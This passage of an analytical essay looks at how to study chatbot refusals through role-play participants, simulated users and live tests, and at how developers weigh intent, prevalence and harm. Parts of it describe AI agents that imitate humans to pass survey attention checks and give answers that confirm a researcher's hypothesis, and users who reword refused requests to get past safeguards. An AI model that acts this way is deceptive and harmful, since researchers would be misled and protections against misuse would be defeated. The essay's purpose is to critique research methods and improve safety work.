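| 40 and over | 50% | 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |

The unweighted sample gives an effect of 2.0 points. Weighting by age gives 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.88. The true effect among fraudsters is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Weighting fully corrects for age but reduces the error only from 1.62 to 1.50, because nearly all of the error comes from intention. Adding education or income would help only if they were proxies for intention.

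Something similar may have happened with the Mechanical Turk data. Redmiles and colleagues found a significant difference on 14 questions before weighting by demographics and on 11 after. In an earlier report on the research, Redmiles, Kross and colleagues (2017) suggested that the workers differed from the public in internet skill rather than in age or education.

A researcher could in principle weight responses by participants' real intentions, but only if some participants had the intention being studied and admitted it. If one crowdworker in 100 were a fraudster, a sample of 480 would include about five, and most of them probably wouldn't admit it. Assigning participants a role is supposed to make up for this gap. A more representative sample of the public would therefore do little to improve a study of malicious users unless its members also adopted the role.

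### Answers written by AI

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that crowdwork platforms appeal to researchers because they promise fully human answers. But by 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had documented crowdworkers using language models to write their answers. In a 2024 survey on Prolific, 34% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

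Most refusal studies ask for ratings, which take less effort than writing, so participants have less reason to seek help. A participant who is unsure how a hacker would feel about being refused could still ask a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that when people consult a model while forming their answers, the data look human but contain distortions from the model.

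An AI agent can also complete the whole survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. A prompt of about 500 words gave the agent an age, income, education and home state. It kept track of its earlier answers, imitated human reading speeds and mouse movements, and made and corrected typing errors.

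The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time. It could also produce what amounts to a demand effect by inferring a researcher's hypothesis and giving answers that confirmed it.

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he gave the agent the survey directly. On a commercial platform, an agent would also need an account with a believable history and have to avoid detection across many studies. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

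Estimates of how common agents are vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026), Westwood said that nobody outside the company could verify the results because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

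Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and found failure rates on seven platforms ranging from 6% on Prolific to 41%. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed, so some of the online failures were probably human. If people online fail as often as people tested in person, and every agent fails, agents made up (6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 4%, of the Prolific sample. People at home may be more distracted and fail more often, which would make the true share smaller.

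Contamination on that scale would not overturn the main result about refusals. If 4% of respondents were AI agents and each rated a bare refusal 3 points less frustrating than a human would, the average frustration rating would fall by 0.12 points, much less than the gaps of 1.5 to 2 points that Zheng and colleagues found between a bare refusal and partial compliance. If 40% were agents, the average would fall by 1.2 points, so the choice of platform matters a lot.

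### What platforms do about it

Gordon (2026), a researcher at Prolific, describes the company's countermeasures in *Authenticity checks*. One check, introduced in May 2025, looks for signs such as pasted text and switching between browser tabs. Another, launched in February 2026, looks for automated software. In the company's test, this second check caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and passed every human participant. Ordinary attention checks were nearly useless for telling agents from humans, since humans passed 86% of them and agents 68%.

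A detector could score perfectly on 125 surveys and still miss about 2% of agents. Prolific also built the hardest of the five agents itself, and other people's agents may behave differently. Identity checks like CloudResearch's make it harder to open hundreds of false accounts, but they can't stop a verified worker from handing a survey to an agent.

In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson reports that AI agents account for less than 0.1% of CloudResearch's traffic, and that a handful were sophisticated. This figure includes only the agents the company detected. Litman and Gordon both still consider careless or dishonest humans the bigger problem, although they work for companies that sell access to human participants.

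### Language models as simulated users

Some researchers deliberately replace participants with *simulated users*, which are language models instructed to act as people with particular goals. A simulated user costs little and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons with human users were still scarce, but researchers have since run several.

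The largest study is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight, from a standard test of AI agents. A language model normally simulates the customer in that test. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers instead and compared them with 31 simulators.

They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six measures and took the average. Four measures concern behaviour, such as how customers share information and react to mistakes. If people expressed anger in 10% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, its score for anger would be 2 × 5 / (10 + 5), or 67%. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how highly customers rate it.

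The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and showed little frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. They also rated the service too generously, with GPT-5.1 overestimating overall quality by 18% of the scale.

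Newer models are now available, but Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators. Four models trained specially to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) still lists excessive helpfulness and revealing information too early among the known faults of simulated users.

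*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the same test. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the results. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

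The human customers in the study by Zhou and colleagues were Prolific workers who had read a description of what they were supposed to want, and none of them needed a flight. The score of 76.0 therefore measures how closely a simulator resembles a role player, not a real customer. If the workers showed less frustration than people trying to save a real trip, a simulator that matched them perfectly would also show too little.

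### A harmless model in a malicious role

With simulated users, researchers can study harmful intentions without recruiting criminals. But developers train most language models to avoid causing harm, and this training can affect how a model plays someone who wants to cause it. Westwood came across this problem by accident when his agent consistently refused to endorse two items on a questionnaire measuring desire for chaos. He thinks safety training was probably part of the reason. A small change to the prompt could fix the problem, but a researcher has to notice the refusal first.

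A model may also accept the role but play it too mildly. The simulators that quietly changed course after an agent's mistake might give up just as politely after a refusal. In Kireyev's records, however, many users who were refused rephrased their requests or tried to get round the safeguards. A study using simulators that give up after a refusal would underestimate how persistent malicious users are.

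Ratings are likely to be worse still. In Pasch's comparison, GPT-4o favoured ethical refusals nearly four times as often as real users did. A model with that tendency could write a fraudster's requests convincingly and then rate the chatbot's refusal as satisfactory. Its ratings, like those of a disapproving crowdworker, would understate how much malicious users mind refusals.

A researcher could remove the politeness by using a model without safety training, or by instructing a model to be stubborn and angry. But the researcher would then be choosing how angry the fraudster gets, and the ratings would partly reflect that choice. To check that choice, the researcher would need to compare the model's reactions with those of real fraudsters, whom crowdworker samples lack.

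Like human role players, simulated users are more useful for testing the chatbot than for predicting real users' judgments. A safeguard that a simulated user gets past after 20 attempts has failed, whether or not a real attacker would have tried that many times.

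## What these studies can justify about deployment policy

Role players and simulated users can expose a safeguard that fails, but a developer also has to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse. Zheng and colleagues used their ratings to address that decision. They found that the assigned motive barely changed how participants felt about refusals, and concluded that effective safeguards require "focusing on crafting thoughtful refusals rather than detecting intent".

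Better refusals are worth having, but even if the finding is correct, it is not a reason to stop detecting intent. Developers try to detect harmful intent to prevent harm, which the ratings don't measure. Similarly, a pharmacist should check prescriptions even though customers with forged ones probably dislike leaving empty-handed about as much as customers with real ones.

### What the conclusion takes for granted

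The conclusion depends on several premises that the experiment did not test, including that participants adopted their roles and that people with real harmful aims react as the role players did. Zheng and colleagues could not confirm the first. On the second, researchers do not seem to have compared role players' ratings of refusals with those of real fraudsters or hackers. Comparisons in other settings, such as job applications and online banking, often found differences between role players and people who were really in those situations.

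The conclusion also assumes that a refusal policy should aim to satisfy users. Participants liked full answers best even when playing someone malicious, so a developer who cared only about satisfaction would never refuse. Zheng and colleagues call this preference concerning, which shows that they have another aim in mind.

OpenAI rejects satisfaction as the sole aim for a different reason. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The concern there is users' own longer-term interests, such as not sending an angry email they would regret, so approval can be a poor guide even when nobody else is at risk.

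The last premise is that partial answers are safe. They were safe in the experiment because the queries were mild and the researchers screened every reply. On a real service, the model has to write the partial answer itself and judge which details would help an attacker. A patient user can also ask several general questions and combine the answers.

Zheng and colleagues partly contradict their own conclusion when they remark that accurate intent detection "still adds substantial value". Their regression doesn't support the remark, but it is right because a developer who knew which users were malicious could answer everyone else in full.

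### When the developer does not know the intention

The best defence of the conclusion is that developers seldom have this knowledge. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a chatbot "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. In an example from OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display could be planning a party, doing a school project or building explosives.

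Guessing a user's intention from the wording of a request can also go badly wrong. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an older OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". Anyone refused could therefore have got the information by rewording the request.

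If a chatbot has to give the same reply to everyone who sends a request, it is useful to have a reply that people accept whatever their motive. Zheng and colleagues make this argument when they call partial compliance well suited to cases where the user's intent is uncertain.

This defence supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. It requires evidence that legitimate users will put up with a partial answer, and the benign half of the experiment provides some. It also requires evidence that malicious users can't do much with a partial answer. The experiment does not provide this, and whether those users like the answer hardly matters.

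Developers sometimes have evidence of intent, because some users say what they are planning and others reveal it over a long conversation. Developers can also improve the wording of refusals without giving up detection. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method for making refusals more constructive while keeping the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers.

### Adding prevalence and harm

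Suppose many people send the same request and the chatbot gives them all the same response, *r*. The average value of that response per request is

*V*(*r*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ [*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*r*) − *h*ᵢ(*r*)].

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of senders with intention *i*, *u*ᵢ is how much the response benefits them, and *h*ᵢ is the harm they cause others with it. The weight *w*ᵢ is how much the developer cares about benefiting that kind of user. A developer might set it to zero for fraudsters, but it is 1 for everybody in the example below.

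The example measures benefit with the average satisfaction ratings from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The harm figures are invented. One point of harm is as bad as lowering one user's satisfaction by one point. Benign users cause no harm, while a malicious user causes 1,000 points of harm with a full answer, 200 with a partial answer and none after a redirection or a bare refusal. The last column multiplies the harm by ten.

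| Response | Half malicious, harm ignored | 0.5% malicious, harm ignored | 0.5% malicious, harm included | 0.5% malicious, ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | **5.55** | **5.70** | 0.70 | −44.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.10 | 4.10 | **3.10** | −5.90 |
| Redirection | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.70 | **2.70** |
| Bare refusal | 2.05 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Half of the exchanges in the experiment had a malicious motive. If harm is ignored, reducing that share to 0.5% barely changes the values, because the ratings were similar under both motives, and the full answer is best with either share. If harm is included, partial compliance is best with a 0.5% share, with a value of 4.10 − 0.005 × 200 = 3.10. If the harm is ten times greater, redirection is best.

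Once harm is included, the best policy depends heavily on the share of senders who are malicious. With the smaller harm figures, the full answer is best if fewer than 0.2% of senders are malicious, partial compliance is best between 0.2% and 0.7%, and redirection is best above that. If half the senders were malicious, as in the experiment, partial compliance would score 4.10 − 100 = −95.90. A developer who assumed the experiment's even split would therefore refuse far too often.

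A role-play study measures the benefit, *u*ᵢ, but not prevalence or harm, and its measurements are more credible for benign users than for malicious ones. The weights are a moral choice. The benign ratings matter here because partial compliance scores only 0.40 points higher than redirection in the fourth column, so an error of half a point could reverse their order.

If malicious intent has a prevalence of 0.5%, even an error of 6 points in the malicious ratings, the largest possible on a 7-point scale, would change the value of a response by only 0.03 points. The finding that motive doesn't affect satisfaction therefore has almost no bearing on which response is best.

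How malicious users act after a refusal matters much more, because it affects the harm. The example assumes that redirection prevents all harm, but many refused users in Kireyev's records kept trying. A frustration rating doesn't show how many malicious users would succeed. If one in ten eventually got the full answer, harm under redirection would average 100 points per malicious user, and the value of redirection would fall from 2.70 to 2.20.

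The same figures can be used to estimate the value of detecting intent. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malicious users and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. The chatbot redirects everyone the detector flags and gives everyone else a full answer. The average value is then 4.54, compared with 3.10 for giving everyone a partial answer. With the same false alarm rate, the detector is worth using if it catches more than about half of malicious users.

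If the developer knows only the words of an ambiguous query, the detector flags both kinds of user equally often. If it flags 5% of each, the value is only 0.80, and partial compliance for everyone is much better. The defence of Zheng and colleagues is right about this case, but a developer has to find out how common it is.

### The reasons developers give

OpenAI has moved some way towards the approach that Zheng and colleagues recommend, but its stated reason is harm, not ratings of this kind. Yuan and colleagues describe *safe-completion* training, which the company introduced with GPT-5. This method mainly judges the model's reply, whereas earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse.

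During training, one automated grader scores how helpful a reply is and another scores how safe it is, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. For example, a complete but clearly dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe general answer 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can while staying safe.

For requests related to crime, OpenAI treats a reply as unsafe if it provides *meaningful facilitation*, meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may broadly describe well-known methods of car theft but should not give detailed instructions. It should also refuse a user who clearly states a harmful intention, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

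Yuan and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether partial answers are safe. They tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's real traffic. GPT-5's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's when the intent was unclear and 10 points higher when it was malicious. But GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways.

In a fairer comparison between two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method improved safety when intent was unclear. But it slightly reduced safety on malicious requests about illicit activity, where partial answers are riskiest. The researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe. This evidence suggests that a well-trained model can give partial answers without much additional risk, though a developer can't assume that they are safe.

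The reported gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. An automated grader rated replies from 1 to 4, and its instructions gave a hard refusal as an example of a 1. Replacing hard refusals with almost any relevant reply would therefore raise the score, whether or not users found it useful.

OpenAI also had outside reviewers compare pairs of replies to 2,000 of the prompts, with three to five reviewers per pair. In the controlled test, they found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the older method's in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the older method's.

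These reviewers had not written the prompts, and nobody told them to imagine that they had. They judged the replies as onlookers, so their judgments are suitable for assessing whether the public would consider a reply dangerous, but less suitable for predicting how the person who sent the prompt would feel about it.

### Telling users that an answer is incomplete

Unlike partial compliance, OpenAI's safe-completion approach does not hide the refusal. In the published example, GPT-5 first states which technical details it won't provide, then gives general guidance and offers other help. The role-play experiment did not test this combination of refusal, reasons, general information and redirection.

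Partial compliance may be popular partly because it hides a refusal. Hiding a refusal also conflicts with OpenAI's stated value of honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A nurse who asks about dangerous drug combinations and gets a deliberately vague reply may believe it is complete. Study participants who rate the reply immediately have no chance to discover what it left out.

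A researcher could test this by adding one sentence to the partial answer, such as "I've left out some details for safety reasons". If ratings stayed high, developers could give honest partial answers with little loss in ratings. If they fell to the level of an ordinary refusal, the advantage of partial compliance would depend on users not noticing that details were missing.

### Where user studies enter refusal policy

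The October 2026 Model Spec gives intent more attention. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America, a new section explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. This is mainly meant to help models serve their users, but the same context can reveal a harmful plan.

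Some of OpenAI's limits apply regardless of user preferences. One of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits any use of its models to facilitate very severe harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz reports that these principles did not change in the 2026 version. User ratings would therefore not justify removing a refusal to help with a weapon, however much users disliked it.

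Anthropic also bases its restrictions on harm. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) says that a team monitors use of its products for violations and may warn users, limit their access or suspend them. Other safeguards block some outputs in real time. A company that can look at an account's activity over time has more evidence about intent than a single query provides.

User feedback mostly enters at a different stage. OpenAI lists four common reasons for changing the Model Spec: public feedback, problems staff notice during development and testing, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities or products. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* also mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, which OpenAI used to help measure how well its models followed an earlier version of the Spec.

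This kind of feedback can show that a rule is confusing or that a chatbot refuses harmless requests. A good role-play study could contribute in the same way by showing that a certain style of refusal annoys people with ordinary needs, but it could not show how dangerous the refused information is.

### Which claims need which evidence

| Claim | What a role-play study contributes | What else a developer needs |
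|---|---|---|
| These wordings are worth testing | Usually enough evidence | Nothing more before a trial |
| Benign users prefer this refusal | A good first ranking when the differences are large | Ratings from people with their own requests, and checks on role adoption |
| This refusal will drive users away | Very little | A randomised test on a live product that follows users for weeks |
| Malicious users will react this way | Hypotheses to test | Experiments with paid motives, and studies of people who hold the intention |
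| The chatbot should refuse these requests | Part of the cost to benign users | Estimates of prevalence and harm |

Choosing wordings to test requires the least evidence because a mistake does little harm. If a style that role players liked does badly in a trial, the developer has only wasted the trial, but a wrong decision about which requests to answer can injure people who never used the chatbot.

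A developer would also need evidence from longer conversations, higher-stakes requests and users outside the United States before applying the finding about partial compliance more widely.

### Checking whether the role matters

Researchers could make role-play experiments more informative without recruiting unusual participants. The simplest improvements are to pair every reply with both motives, assign those pairs to participants at random, and show some participants only one motive.

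A third group could read the same exchanges without playing a role. If people told to play a hacker gave the same ratings as people reading about one, the role probably added nothing. If their ratings differed, the instruction had some effect, although participants might still be acting out a stereotype.

Researchers could also measure how much participants want the information by letting them choose, after a refusal, between finishing the study and spending another minute trying to get an answer. People who don't care about the answer would mostly leave. This has an advantage over asking participants how absorbed they felt, since the men in Geller's experiment were poor judges of their own involvement.

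Testing whether motive changes the advantage of partial compliance would require a large experiment. Suppose each participant rates one reply under one of two motives, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.45-point difference in that advantage between the motives at the usual 5% significance level. The number rises to about 4,200 at the 0.5% level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

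### Paying participants to want the answer

Researchers can make an assigned goal real by paying participants to achieve it. For example, they could give a chatbot a harmless code word to protect and pay participants $2 for obtaining it. A random half of the participants would read that the code word's owner is happy to share it. The rest would read that obtaining it takes $2 from another participant. The chatbot would refuse everybody, using a randomly chosen strategy, and participants could keep trying for ten minutes.

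In this experiment, a refusal leaves participants worse off, and some of them have a selfish reason for wanting the answer. The researcher could record how often participants rephrase the request, when they give up, and how frustrated they say they are. This would test whether people with a harmful motive react differently from people with a harmless one.

Some people in the second group would refuse to take another person's money. The researcher should count them as having stopped, because excluding them would leave only the group's more selfish members. The researcher should also repay anyone who loses money and explain any deception afterwards.

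The results would apply best to small acts of dishonesty, because someone who wants $2 for a code word differs from someone who has spent months planning a fraud. Still, if motive made no difference even with real money at stake, the original finding would be more convincing.

### Recruiting people who hold the intention

Researchers can recruit people who already have an ordinary request, such as IT specialists with a security problem, and compare their ratings with those of crowdworkers playing IT specialists. This known-groups comparison for refusals would show how large the error from role-playing is when the motive is harmless.

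Security consultants hired to break into their clients' networks could help with the next step. They want information about getting past defences and know which details are valuable, so a vague answer is unlikely to satisfy them. But they have permission and don't fear arrest, so they represent a hacker's expertise better than a hacker's aims.

Studying people with criminal aims would address the question more directly but would be much harder to justify. Criminologists have recruited imprisoned burglars for simulated burglaries, and researchers could ask people convicted of fraud to use a chatbot in an invented scenario. Prisoners may feel unable to refuse, or may hope that taking part will help them get released. An independent ethics board should therefore check that taking part has no effect on their sentence or treatment.

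Participants could also incriminate themselves. Researchers should avoid asking about crimes the police don't know about, keep as little identifying information as possible, and explain before the study under what circumstances they would have to report a threat. The chatbot's replies should contain nothing that would help with a real fraud, even though this means participants lose less when it refuses.

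Even a well-run study of this kind would mostly reach people who were caught. They may be less careful than other fraudsters, or may have committed their crimes before chatbots existed. Their reactions would be better evidence than a crowdworker's guess, but a developer shouldn't treat those reactions as typical of everyone with a harmful aim.

### Testing refusals on a live product

A company can learn whether refusals drive users away by randomly varying the refusals' wording for real users and recording who comes back. If 80% of refused users normally return within a month, the company would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. A popular chatbot could probably reach that number quickly.

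The safest version of the experiment varies only the wording of refusals. The company first decides which requests to refuse, and every group receives a refusal that withholds the same information, so nobody gets dangerous help because of the experiment. The test can compare a bare refusal with one that gives reasons, for example, but it can't compare either with a more informative partial answer.

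Varying how much the chatbot reveals is acceptable only when the possible harm is small, as with a joke that some people find tasteless. A company should not answer a random selection of dangerous requests as an experiment, because the information might be used against people who never agreed to take part, and no benefit to the research would make up for that.

Even a change of wording can hurt someone; a curt reply, for example, could discourage a person in a crisis from seeking help. Companies should therefore leave such conversations out of routine tests and study them only with consent and clinical supervision. For less sensitive requests, users should at least know that the company runs experiments and be able to opt out. People outside the product team should review the plan and be able to stop the test.

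In a live test, researchers also have to record suspensions separately. If the company suspends users for suspicious requests, they can't return, and the data may otherwise make it look as though a refusal drove them away. The researchers still don't know why most users made their requests, so the average result mainly describes people with harmless aims.

Developers can't use live tests to set the threshold for refusing the most dangerous requests, because the harm is too rare to observe and too serious to risk. They have to estimate this harm using uplift trials, expert judgment and records of past misuse. Since prevalence is also uncertain, they should check whether the preferred response changes across the plausible range. In the invented example, the best response changed twice between a prevalence of 0.1% and 1%, and ratings are too imprecise to show where in that range the true prevalence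 lies.
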